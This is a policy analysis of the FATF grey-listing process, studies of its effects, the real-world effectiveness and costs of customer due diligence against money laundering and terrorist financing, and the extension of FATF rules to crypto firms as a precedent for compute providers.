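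To leave the grey list, a country must complete all or nearly all of its action plan. Assessors then visit to confirm that the reforms are in place and that the country is likely to sustain them, and the plenary decides whether to remove it. The FATF added Monaco to the list in June 2024. By mid-October 2026 it had found Monaco's plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). After a successful visit, the plenary removed Monaco on 30 October, 28 months after it was listed. Its regional body, MONEYVAL, continues to monitor it.

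The same plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and added none. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June, and 18 remain: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq were added in June.

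The black list still has three countries. The FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for enhanced due diligence on Myanmar. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that the FATF has warned it will consider countermeasures against Myanmar if it sees no further progress by February 2027. Vietnam has the same deadline to show tangible improvements.

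The lists contain no large Western economies, partly because these countries have better laws. But members also set the thresholds, and in the review before the current round they rejected a proposal to lower the score at which countries come under closer scrutiny.

### Pakistan, 2018 to 2022

A country can enter the grey-listing process through a nomination as well as a poor evaluation. The United States nominated Pakistan in February 2018 with the support of Britain, France and Germany, and the FATF grey-listed it that June. Pakistan had already been on an earlier version of the list from 2012 to 2015.

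Pakistan's government accepted a 27-item action plan, nearly all of it about terrorist financing. The country had to find and shut down unlicensed money-transfer businesses, control cash couriers, freeze the assets of people and groups under UN sanctions, and show that its courts were convicting and punishing terrorist financiers. In October 2019 the Asia/Pacific Group published its evaluation of Pakistan. Only ten of the country's 40 grades for laws were in the top two categories, and it scored low on ten of the 11 outcomes.

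That same month the FATF judged that Pakistan had largely addressed five of the 27 items, although all the deadlines had passed, and threatened further action if Pakistan did not finish by February 2020. The count rose to 14 in February 2020 and to 21 in October. The main round of legislation came between those two dates. Parliament amended the Anti-Terrorism Act and the law that gives effect to Security Council sanctions, and passed a new law on legal assistance to other countries. In August the Senate, where the opposition had a majority, rejected two more bills, one to tighten the money-laundering law and one to regulate religious endowments in Islamabad. The government called a joint sitting of both houses on 16 September, which passed the two bills and a further amendment on terrorism investigations.

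By June 2021 Pakistan had largely addressed 26 of the 27 items in its first plan. The FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan of seven items, mostly about money laundering and based on the 2019 evaluation. Many Pakistanis thought the FATF was changing the requirements partway through. The FATF found both plans substantially complete in June 2022, sent a team to Pakistan later that summer and removed the country from the list on 21 October 2022. By then the Asia/Pacific Group had raised Pakistan's grades for its laws, with 38 of the 40 in the upper categories.

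Pakistan went from ten good grades to 38 in less than three years. This was a large legal change, and it happened even though a Senate majority opposed two of the bills. But the follow-up re-graded only the laws, so the ten low grades for results stayed in place. Grey-listing was also not the only pressure on Pakistan, which was in a balance-of-payments crisis and needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund. The loan, agreed in 2019, came with commitments on the same reforms.

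The Pakistan case also suggests that politics can affect which countries are grey-listed. The Institute for Financial Integrity describes evaluations as designed to be technical and apolitical, and the grading largely fits that description, but governments choose which countries to nominate. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts. The evaluation showed that Pakistan's weaknesses were real, but other countries with similar grades attracted no such campaign.

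### Why a list without legal force hurts

The FATF does not ask banks to cut off grey-listed countries, or even to apply enhanced due diligence to them. Suppose a bank in Nairobi keeps a dollar account with a bank in New York so that its customers can pay foreign suppliers. Kenya's grey-listing does not oblige the New York bank to change anything, but its compliance staff now have to explain to examiners why they consider the Nairobi bank safe. They may ask for more documents about the Nairobi bank's customers, question more of its payments or raise its fees. If the account earns little, closing it may be the cheapest option.

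National rules add to this pressure in different ways. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network tells American banks that they should consider the FATF's view of a country when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The National Law Review notes that grey-listing alone does not require enhanced checks on every customer with a link to the country, and that binding duties come from US law. India's central bank told firms that the FATF's advisories do not rule out legitimate trade with listed countries, according to Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026).

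HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that under British law, firms must apply enhanced due diligence to any customer established in a country on the FATF's black list. The legal definition refers to the FATF's list itself, so when the FATF adds a country, the duty extends to it without a vote in Parliament. Until 30 June 2026, the duty also covered grey-listed countries. The European Union requires enhanced checks for countries on its own high-risk list, which generally follows the FATF's.

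The Institute for Financial Integrity notes that many banks now also feed a country's evaluation grades into their own risk scores, and that clients in badly rated countries may face closer checks or rejection. This gives the affected local banks and exporters a reason to lobby their government for reform. That lobbying is probably the most important step in the mechanism, because a finance minister can ignore foreign demands more easily than those of local bankers who are about to lose their dollar accounts.

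Julia Morse, a political scientist, calls this market enforcement and explains it in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). Her argument implies that listing should work best on countries that depend on foreign banks, and poorly on countries that have little to lose. North Korea and Iran, both on the black list, are consistent with that. Sanctions largely cut them off from international banking anyway, and years of listing have changed little in either country.

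Pressure from banks is an imprecise way to make countries follow the rules, because banks respond to their own costs and legal risks. Their reaction depends as much on how profitable a country's business is as on how weak its laws are. A small, poor country with few transactions can lose its accounts over faults that banks would tolerate in a large market.

### What the studies found

Morse tested her argument in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She used a statistical model to compare how long listed and unlisted countries took to criminalize terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard. Listed countries moved faster, and the effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to international banking. That second finding supports the market explanation, because general political pressure from the FATF would not obviously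 work better on countries with more foreign banking business. However, governments in those countries may still have been more willing to reform for other reasons.

In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. They separately estimated falls of 3.0% of GDP in foreign direct investment, 2.9% in purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6% in other flows such as bank loans.

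Grey-listed countries tend to have weak institutions, and many also have political crises or failing banks. Any of these could scare off investors even without a listing. To account for this, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select, from a large set of economic and political variables, the ones that mattered most for inflows or for listing. This is better than choosing a handful of controls by hand, but it can only adjust for what the data contain. If a banking scandal led both to a country's listing and to investors leaving, and no variable captured the scandal, the estimated effect of listing would wrongly include the investors' exit.

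Other studies have found weaker effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. It found that the number of payments listed countries received from abroad fell by up to 10%, but the number they sent did not change, and there was little evidence of an effect on trade or other flows. *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Robert Kudrle, 2009) compared banking activity in tax havens before and after international bodies blacklisted many of them around 2000, and found no substantial and consistent effect.

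These results conflict less than they seem to. Kudrle studied havens whose clients came for secrecy and may not mind a warning about it. Collin and his co-authors counted payments, and a country can receive 10% fewer payments without losing 10% of the value. Kida and Paetzold measured investment, which depends more on reputation. But their estimate is large enough to doubt, since few economies could lose inflows of that size for several years without a visible crisis, and many grey-listed countries did not have one.

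Comparing listed countries before and after listing cannot separate the effect of the listing from the effect of the weak institutions that led to it. Comparing listed with unlisted countries works better, provided that the measured outcome followed parallel trends in both groups before the listing. Monthly data help because a fall that begins in the month of the announcement is hard to attribute to institutions that had been weak for years.

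The entry thresholds offer a stronger test in principle. A country with 20 weak grades for its laws qualifies for review and one with 19 may not, although their laws are almost equally weak, so a later difference between them would be evidence that the process had an effect. In practice, governments know the thresholds and spend months arguing over individual grades, so a country with 19 may have better negotiators. Few countries are close to the threshold. Those that qualify also have a year to reform before the FATF lists them, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the threat of listing and the listing itself, which is more useful for judging whether the whole system changes laws.

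Britain's rule change could also help show why grey-listed countries lose business. Since 30 June 2026 British firms have had no automatic legal duty to apply enhanced checks to customers in grey-listed countries, while firms in the European Union still have one for countries on the EU's own list. If British business with those countries recovers and EU business does not, the legal duty caused much of the loss. If neither recovers, the banks' own caution was probably the main cause.

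## Have the checks stopped terrorists, and what have they cost?

Customer checks are unlikely to help a bank spot a small terrorist plot in advance, because such plots need little money and their payments look ordinary. The checks help more after an attack, when investigators use the records to find accomplices, and probably also against organisations that need millions of dollars a year. Many firms do the checks poorly. The checks burden banks, their customers, and the people and charities that banks turn away, but nobody has measured this burden well enough to compare it with the benefits.

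### Whether firms ask who the customer is

The most direct evidence comes from *Global Shell Games*, for which the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients, asking about shell companies. A shell company has no real business of its own but can own property and hold bank accounts, usually for lawful reasons. Investigators who trace money to one can get no further if nobody has recorded who controls it. The firm that forms the company is usually best placed to ask for a passport.

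The senders were 21 invented consultants who said they wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would need. Of the replies, 48% contained no request for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo ID, and 22% contained no request for any documents.

About half of the emails in the international sample went unanswered, as did 77% of those in a separate American sample. The researchers tested whether silence was a way of turning away suspicious customers by writing to the silent firms under another name and asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that email too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

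Firms in developed countries did worse at checking customers' identities than firms in tax havens. On average, a customer would have had to approach 7.8 firms in developed countries before one offered to set up a company without asking about identity, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. Only ten of the 1,722 firms in the American sample met the international standard. The United States did not license such firms at the time, which means many of them were failing to meet a standard their government had never imposed.

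Foreign pressure may explain part of the havens' better record. In eight of the countries that received at least 25 emails, no firm offered an anonymous company. Three of these countries, the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Israel, had been on the FATF's 2000 blacklist. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that firms in tax havens responded to emails that cited international law. But the Philippines had also been on the blacklist, and its firms ranked near the bottom, so listing alone did not make firms careful.

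In some emails the researchers hinted at terrorism by presenting the sender as a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. For the international sample, the table compares the replies to these emails with those to a sender from a low-risk country such as Denmark or New Zealand.

| Firm's response | Low-risk sender (1,118 emails) | Hint of terrorism (425 emails) |
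|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 58.1% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Asked for certified identity documents | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Asked for weaker proof | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Asked for no documents | 8.7% | 5.4% |

The hint made it harder to get an anonymous company. On average, the suspicious customer would have had to approach 18.5 firms to get one, and the low-risk customer 11.5. Most of the difference arose because fewer firms answered the suspicious customer. Among firms that replied, about 13% were willing to serve the suspicious customer without documents, compared with about 16% for the low-risk one. One provider noticed that the suspicious customer seemed to want anonymity and offered it "for an extra $25".

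The researchers did not buy any companies, so they measured only what firms said they would require. Some firms might have asked for a passport later.

Banks behaved similarly. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies and used them to ask banks around the world for corporate accounts. They used 12 companies to approach 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Companies with links to Pakistan, chosen to represent terrorist-financing risk, received fewer replies and more refusals. But banks tended to accept or reject risky customers outright, whereas the FATF's approach calls for questioning them more closely. Overall, banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. They were also indifferent to whether a company claimed revenue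 of $500,000 or $30 million a year, which suggests that staff were following a routine without weighing risk or profit.

The results show no clear improvement over time. Findley, Gullo and colleagues repeated the shell-company experiment in 2020 and 2021 for *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022). This time 10% of emails led to an offer without documents, up from 8.7% a decade earlier, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds covered different pools of firms, so the apparent decline may not be real. Governments had meanwhile passed many new laws on company ownership. Some created public registers of beneficial owners, including a British one that listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, but did not check the entries.

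The FATF's figures show the same gap between laws and practice. It reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012 according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Ratings for results have been far lower, especially in poor countries. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate". Marcus Pleyer, then its president, said in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "tick-box approach". Their criticism is more credible because both had reason to defend the system.

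### What made American banks comply

The early history of the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law underlying American rules against money laundering, shows how long banks can neglect a duty that nobody enforces. The Act requires banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. In January 1985, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received 68,218 of these reports nationwide.

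The next month the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to breaking the Act. It had failed to report $1.22 billion in cash it moved between the United States and Europe over four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crocker Fined $2 Million; Kept Cash Dealings Quiet*. The bank was fined $500,000, about 0.04% of the unreported sum. This was still the largest fine any bank had paid for such an offence, and the case drew wide publicity because investigators had come across the transfers while looking into a Boston family with alleged ties to organised crime (The Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*).

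Other banks then re-examined their books, and several large ones announced that they had not fully complied either (The Christian Science Monitor, *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders*). By early 1986 the IRS was receiving more than 270,000 reports a month, four times the earlier number (Los Angeles Times, *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers*, 1986). Larger penalties followed, including $2.25 million for Crocker National Bank and $4.75 million for Bank of America (Los Angeles Times, *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*).

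The Treasury could catch the Massachusetts banks because it could compare the cash arriving at regional offices of the Federal Reserve with the cash that local banks had reported (Los Angeles Times, 1985). When far more cash arrived than banks had reported, some banks had to be leaving out transactions. Few other customer checks allow a comparison like this. No outside tally shows how many beneficial owners a bank has failed to identify, so supervisors have to inspect its files or pose as customers.

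The emails to American firms suggest the same role for enforcement. When the sender mentioned that the IRS enforced disclosure rules, the share of firms willing to act without documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Mentioning the FATF and possible penalties made no significant difference in the international sample, but the FATF, unlike the IRS with American firms, cannot punish firms directly.

### Why small plots look like ordinary life

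Careful banks would probably not have stopped the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a 9/11 Commission staff study by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, puts the cost of the plot at $400,000 to $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. The hijackers spent it mainly on flight lessons, travel, rent, food and cars. Banks' controls at the time were designed to catch drug money and large frauds, and according to the study they "were never intended to, and could not" detect such routine transactions.

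The 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, an appendix to the study, traces each payment. Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, a helper in Dubai, sent $119,500 to the United States in six wire transfers between April and September 2000. The last was for $70,000. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, was annoyed when he heard about it because he thought so large a sum would attract attention. Ali was not worried because he worked for a computer wholesaler and knew that computer companies in Dubai often sent such amounts. None of the plot's transfers aroused significant suspicion.

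Most plots cost much less. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa cost about $10,000. *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018), from the Barcelona research institute IEMed, gives about $10,000 for the 2004 Madrid train bombings and $14,000 for the 2005 London bombings.

*The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) examined 40 cells that had plotted attacks in Western Europe. Three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, according to the summary from FFI, the Norwegian defence institute that published the study. Nine in ten cells raised some of their own money, most often from members' salaries and savings, and half raised all of it. Only a quarter received money from an international organisation such as al-Qaida, and that share fell over time. Oftedal relied on court documents and press reports, so the costs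 are estimates and the study leaves out plots that never came to light. Even so, a bank would probably find nothing suspicious in a customer saving part of his wages and hiring a van.

Better software would not solve this, because plotters are so rare. Suppose a country has 50 million account holders, 50 of whom are planning attacks, and a monitoring system flags 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags one in every thousand other customers. It would produce 45 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so the police would have to look into more than 1,100 people for each plotter they found. These figures are invented, and they overstate how well a real system would perform, because a plotter who lives on his salary does very little that it could detect.

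The checks may have deterred some people by making it too hard to raise or move money for an attack, but nobody can count plots that never began. The known plots cost little, which suggests that lack of money rarely stopped a small cell.

### What the records are good for

The best argument for customer checks against terrorism comes from the investigation of the 2001 attacks. For his first transfer, Ali used an exchange house in Dubai that required identification, and the staff copied his work identity card and recorded his phone number and work address. The check did not stop the payment, but it helped the FBI identify him after the attacks. He sent his other transfers through a second exchange house that asked for no identification, using false names for most of them. He still left enough personal details for the FBI to identify him with help from the authorities in the United Arab Emirates.

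Roth and his co-authors thought this use of financial records mattered more than trying to cut off al-Qaida's money. They considered it practically impossible to cut the money off completely, but described tracking it as a very effective way to find operatives and disrupt plots. American strategy had already shifted toward tracking by 2004. Outsiders cannot easily check how often the method works, because intelligence agencies seldom disclose this, and Roth's team had access to classified files that they could not publish in full.

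Large organisations are also more exposed to financial checks than small cells. Before the 9/11 attacks, al-Qaida spent about $30 million a year, including an estimated $20 million on support for the Taliban. Most of the rest went to training camps, alliances with other groups, and fighters and their families. A group with such expenses needs regular donors and people to move the money, any of whom could give investigators a lead. If it loses income, it may train fewer people, even though it can still afford a $10,000 bombing.

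But banks see only part of that money. Al-Qaida's core leadership relied less on banks after it moved to Afghanistan in 1996, although its supporters in the Gulf still used them. *Funding in Place* (Bauer and Levitt, 2022) describes later groups that controlled territory and lived off local taxes, extortion, natural resources and the sale of rights to dig for antiquities. It links this trend, together with the spread of self-funded attackers, to growing doubts about the traditional tools against terrorist financing. Banks can make it harder for a group that controls territory to spend its income abroad, but they can do little about cash the group collects at roadblocks.

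### What compliance costs

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) is the best-known attempt to compare the costs of anti-money-laundering rules with their results. Pol estimated that the rules help authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, or 0.1%. He put the cost to banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion a year, more than 100 times what the authorities recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Pol asking whether the real target of the rules is legitimate business.

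All three figures are uncertain, and Pol calls the data "poorly validated" in the abstract reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021). The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that between $800 billion and $2 trillion is laundered each year. That range is very wide, and laundered money is a different quantity from criminal income. But $3 billion is less than 0.4% of even $800 billion, the lowest of these figures, and a 2011 UN study put the share at 0.2%, according to interest.co.nz. Pol's finding that the authorities seize very little is therefore fairly safe.

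The value of seized money does not measure how much crime the rules prevent, just as income from speeding fines does not measure how many accidents speed cameras prevent. In an earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol treated the share of money seized as an interim substitute for a proper measure. He also accepts that the controls have a "profound" effect on the criminals they identify, according to Scoop's *Anti-money laundering rules "almost completely ineffective"*. The cost figure is also imperfect, because banks would do some of these checks anyway to avoid fraud and bad loans.

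Pol's comparison is even less informative about terrorism. If the rules stopped 100 plots that cost $10,000 each, they would intercept $1 million, a thirtieth of one percent of Pol's $3 billion. That amount would be too small to notice in the totals, although stopping the plots might save hundreds of lives. For the same reason, supporters of the rules cannot use large seizures of drug money as evidence that the checks stop terrorists.

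Judge and Kashyap (2024) are more cautious but also have doubts. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, a paper from the Wharton business school, they describe the American system as complicated and expensive and say it "seems far from effective", though they accept that effectiveness is hard to measure. They attribute the problem partly to new rules being added on top of old ones. By June 2026 the US Treasury was preparing an overhaul.

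The number of reports also burdens banks and the officials who receive them. Banks have an incentive to over-report, because missing a report risks a fine and a scandal, while sending a useless one wastes only the time it took to write. The response to the Bank of Boston case fits this incentive. By 1986, banks were sending the IRS 270,000 cash reports a month, or more than three million a year, though a large majority of big cash transactions are innocent. The count shows that banks had started to obey the law, but not how many reports led to an investigation. To judge the reports by their results, a government would have to record which ones investigators opened and what they found.

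### Customers whom banks drop

Banks also save money by de-risking, which means closing the accounts of whole classes of customers or countries without assessing each one. Findley and his colleagues found the same preference for a quick yes or no when banks dealt with the researchers' risky shell companies.

*International Institutions and Spillover Effects* reports that large international banks have closed thousands of correspondent accounts, mostly in smaller economies, and argues that this harms trade. An importer in a small country often needs its bank to guarantee payment to a foreign supplier, and the supplier will accept the guarantee only if a bank it trusts backs it. If the local bank loses its correspondent, the importer may have to pay in advance or give up the purchase, even if it has done nothing suspicious. The study attributes the closures to rules on financial risk as well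 as rules against illicit finance, so customer checks caused only part of the damage.

De-risking can also undermine the aim of the checks. Some customers who lose their bank accounts will turn to cash or hawala brokers, which leave investigators with much less useful records. If the main benefit of customer checks against terrorism is the records they produce, a bank that drops a customer to protect itself may leave the authorities knowing less.

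Regulators took these complaints seriously only after banks began closing accounts. *Illicit Finance, De-risking and Private Infrastructures* notes that scholars had long criticised the rules as unfair or ineffective, with little result. When banks began cutting correspondent relationships, officials asked for the first time in the system's 25 years whether there was too much regulation. Governments needed the banks to keep payments moving, which gave the banks leverage that the scholars lacked.

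### Charities

The FATF had some reason to include charities in the Special Recommendations of 2001. Roth and his co-authors found that al-Qaida raised much of its money through Gulf fund-raisers and Islamic charities, and that some donors did not know where their money went. But this money mainly supported the organisation itself, and Oftedal found that very few of the European plots involved money from charities.

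Charities suffered from the wider suspicion. After the attacks, the US government used emergency economic powers to freeze the assets of organisations inside the United States. It could do so while still investigating, on classified evidence and with only limited court review afterwards. The government could therefore shut down an American charity indefinitely before making its full case. The commission's staff thought such orders might sometimes be necessary when there was no other option, but warned of serious dangers to civil liberties.

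Banks and company-formation firms can shut charities out without being ordered to. The suspicious emails in *Global Shell Games* used work for a Muslim charity as a warning sign because FATF guidance treats it as one. A genuine aid worker from Yemen could have sent much the same message, and 58% of firms would have ignored it. Those non-replies would count as caution in the experiment, but they would keep an honest charity from operating.

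The FATF has since softened its charity standard, which originally called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to misuse. Some governments took this as a reason to restrict the whole sector. The FATF removed the phrase in 2016 and revised the standard again in 2023, asking countries to identify the organisations at real risk and apply proportionate measures to them, without disrupting legitimate charities. Both changes apply to governments, and neither obliges a bank to open an account for a charity it considers too much trouble.

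## What happened when the same rules were extended to crypto firms?

The closest precedent for customer checks by compute providers is probably the FATF's extension of its banking rules to crypto firms in 2018 and 2019. Like compute providers, crypto firms sell a technical service over the internet, often to customers in other countries, and they had not traditionally asked who those customers were. Governments agreed on the rules within a year. Most governments that answer the FATF's surveys have since passed the main law, but by mid-2026 only 40% of the governments that had passed it had acted against a firm over it. The rules also don't cover people who use crypto without going through a firm.

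### From a G20 request to a standard

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital assets that people can send to each other without a bank. A shared public ledger called a blockchain records each transfer. Many people still use a firm, such as an exchange that swaps crypto for ordinary money or a custodian that holds it for them. The FATF calls these firms virtual asset service providers.

The FATF published guidance on virtual currencies in 2015, but its standards did not explain how they applied to crypto firms. In July 2018 the G20's finance ministers and central bankers asked it to clarify this by October, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Clarifies Virtual Asset Regulation* (2018). The FATF met the deadline by amending Recommendation 15, its standard on new technologies. It published a detailed draft in February 2019, consulted the industry on one disputed paragraph,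 and adopted the final text on 21 June 2019, eleven months after the G20's request.

As in 2001, the FATF could move fast because it was mostly applying rules it already had. The draft in its *Public Statement* (2019) would require countries to treat crypto as property or funds under the existing Recommendations. Crypto firms would have to follow Recommendations 10 to 21, which include customer due diligence, record keeping and suspicious transaction reports, with two adjustments. They would have to check even one-off customers whose transactions exceeded $1,000 or €1,000, and a special version of the wire transfer rule would apply.

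Countries also had to license or register crypto firms, keep criminals from owning or running them, and look for firms that operated without a licence. Supervisors needed powers to inspect firms, demand information and withdraw licences. The FATF's *Public Statement on Virtual Assets and Related Providers* (2019) specified that a public authority, rather than an industry body, had to supervise the firms. A country could instead comply by banning crypto firms.

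### One transfer under the Travel Rule

The Travel Rule requires firms to collect, keep and pass on the names and account details of a transfer's sender and recipient. It adapts the wire transfer standard from the Special Recommendations of 2001.

Suppose Mei, a customer of an exchange in Singapore, sends $5,000 in bitcoin to Paul, a customer of an exchange in Paris. The Singapore exchange has already checked Mei's identity. It records her name, address and account details, asks her for Paul's name and account details, and compares both names with sanctions lists. It then sends the information to the Paris exchange securely and without delay.

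The blockchain records the sending and receiving addresses but no names, so the exchanges need a separate channel to share the names, which the FATF allows. The Paris exchange confirms that Paul's details match its records, does its own sanctions check and stores Mei's details. Each exchange vouches only for its own customer, but both keep a record of the two people, which investigators can request later.

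This works only if the Singapore exchange can tell that Paul's address belongs to another firm, and which one. Shearman & Sterling's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes 12 Month Review* lists this among the difficulties the FATF found in 2020, along with incompatible messaging systems. Banks did not have the first problem, because a bank transfer already names the receiving bank.

The rule also depends on the law in both countries. If France had no Travel Rule, the Singapore exchange might have nobody to send Mei's details to, and no assurance that anyone had checked Paul. Notabene, which sells Travel Rule software, says in *5 Key Observations* that firms had little reason to build the technology until countries passed laws, while countries cited the missing technology as a reason to wait. In 2021 the FATF said countries should legislate first.

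### How fast the laws spread

A year after the FATF adopted the standard, 35 of 54 reporting jurisdictions had put it into national law, three of them through bans (Crowdfund Insider's *FATF 12 Month Review on Digital Assets and Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2020)). By 2021 the number was 58 of 128, according to Hogan Lovells. The share fell from 65% to 45%, probably because the later count included many less advanced countries.

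The later figures come from the FATF's seventh progress report on crypto, published in July (FATF, 2026). The table compares what governments said about their Travel Rule laws with the grades assessors gave their crypto laws as a whole.

| Year | Jurisdictions reporting a Travel Rule law | Jurisdictions graded compliant or largely compliant on crypto |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 of 90 (39%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
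| 2024 | 65 of 94 (69%) | 33 of 130 (25%) |
| 2025 | 85 of 117 (73%) | 41 of 138 (30%) |
| 2026 | 91 of 109 (83%) | 52 of 149 (35%) |

Only six more jurisdictions reported a law in 2026 than in 2025, and about half of the ten-point rise to 83% came from fewer jurisdictions answering the survey. Of the 205 jurisdictions that the FATF and its regional bodies cover, 58 did not return the survey, and the FATF assumes that those 58 made no progress. The share of all 205 with a Travel Rule law is 44%, or 49% excluding the 21 that reported banning crypto firms outright.

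The FATF also did not verify governments' answers to the survey. In 2026, 86% said they had assessed the risks of crypto, but assessors found that only 48 of 149 countries had met or mostly met the requirement to assess the risks and act on them. Belgium reported a licensing law, inspections and a Travel Rule, but its 2025 grade on crypto was non-compliant. Some of this gap exists because grades can be several years old and miss recent reforms. Even so, the grades have risen much more slowly than the survey answers.

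Writing the international standard for crypto firms took less than a year, but four years later only 35 jurisdictions reported a law on its best-known requirement. The number then rose quickly. A standard for compute providers might spread faster if fewer countries had to act, since large data centres are in fewer places than crypto users.

### Laws without enforcement

In 2026, 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law (60%) had not issued findings or directives, or taken enforcement or other supervisory action, focused on compliance with it. The summary of the FATF's report, however, gives the share as "almost half".

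The FATF suggests that many of these laws are recent, and that supervisors may be helping firms comply first or may still have cases open. But 65 jurisdictions had already reported having a law in 2024. Even if all 36 that had taken action by 2026 were among them, about 29 would have had a law for roughly two years without taking such action.

Supervisors were more active on crypto in general. Of the 95 jurisdictions that require licences, 77 said they had inspected crypto firms and 67 said they had taken action against at least one. The answers are not always consistent, since some governments reported inspections but had not licensed any firms. In both 2025 and 2026, 76 jurisdictions had issued a licence or registration.

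Enforcement also lagged behind the law in banking, where American banks ignored much of their duty to report cash transactions until prosecutors charged the Bank of Boston. Supervisors of crypto firms have an extra difficulty because they need staff who can trace blockchain transfers and check a messaging system that did not exist when the FATF wrote the rule. Supervisors of compute providers would need similarly scarce technical staff.

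The FATF's usual pressure on governments is also weak for crypto. Recommendation 15 accounts for one of 40 grades and is not among the six key Recommendations that can lead to grey-listing after only a few bad marks. A country could fail completely on crypto and stay off the grey list if its other laws were sound. Once a country is listed for other reasons, the FATF can press it on crypto too, as with the British Virgin Islands, whose action plan includes better supervision of crypto firms.

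### Foreign firms, unlicensed firms and bans

The FATF requires countries to license crypto firms that are set up there and crypto sole traders who are based there. Countries can choose whether to license foreign firms that serve their residents. Of the 114 jurisdictions that answered a question about this in 2026, 50 covered only local firms and 39 also covered at least some foreign ones.

A firm can therefore register where supervision is weak and serve customers elsewhere. The FATF describes firms that advise users to hide their location with a VPN or to give false information. Some ask fewer questions about identity and charge less because they spend less on compliance. Others open an account at a licensed exchange while posing as an ordinary customer, then pass their own customers' trades through it, so the exchange unknowingly serves many people it has not checked. A data centre would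 have the same problem if a customer resold its computing power.

Some countries now require a licence from any crypto firm that advertises to their residents, signs them up or uses the country's payment systems, wherever the firm is based. If a firm refuses to get one, the authorities can warn the public, ask app stores to remove its app, cut it off from local banks or prosecute. The app-store and bank measures work through other companies that the government has power over.

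Cambodia shows how much damage one weak jurisdiction can do. According to the FATF, a financial conglomerate based there laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, much of it from online fraud gangs. At least $37 million of the total came from thefts by North Korean hackers. Assessors graded Cambodia non-compliant on crypto in 2021, and in 2026 its government still reported having no Travel Rule law.

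The share of surveyed jurisdictions that ban some or all crypto business also rose, from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. A government that bans crypto business does not have to build a licensing system, but it still has to find the firms that ignore the ban. Of the 21 countries with full bans, 16 said they had acted against illegal operators, up from nine of 17 a year earlier. Assessors had graded only six of the 33 countries with full or partial bans as largely compliant, and none as fully compliant.

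### The targeted review

At its plenary of 28 to 30 October 2026, the FATF agreed to start a targeted review of countries with large crypto sectors, followed by faster checks on whether they fix the problems it finds. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reports that the FATF will publish results in June and October 2027. The review responds to a declaration by ministers in April 2026. The FATF promised objective selection criteria but had not published them or named the countries by early November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026).

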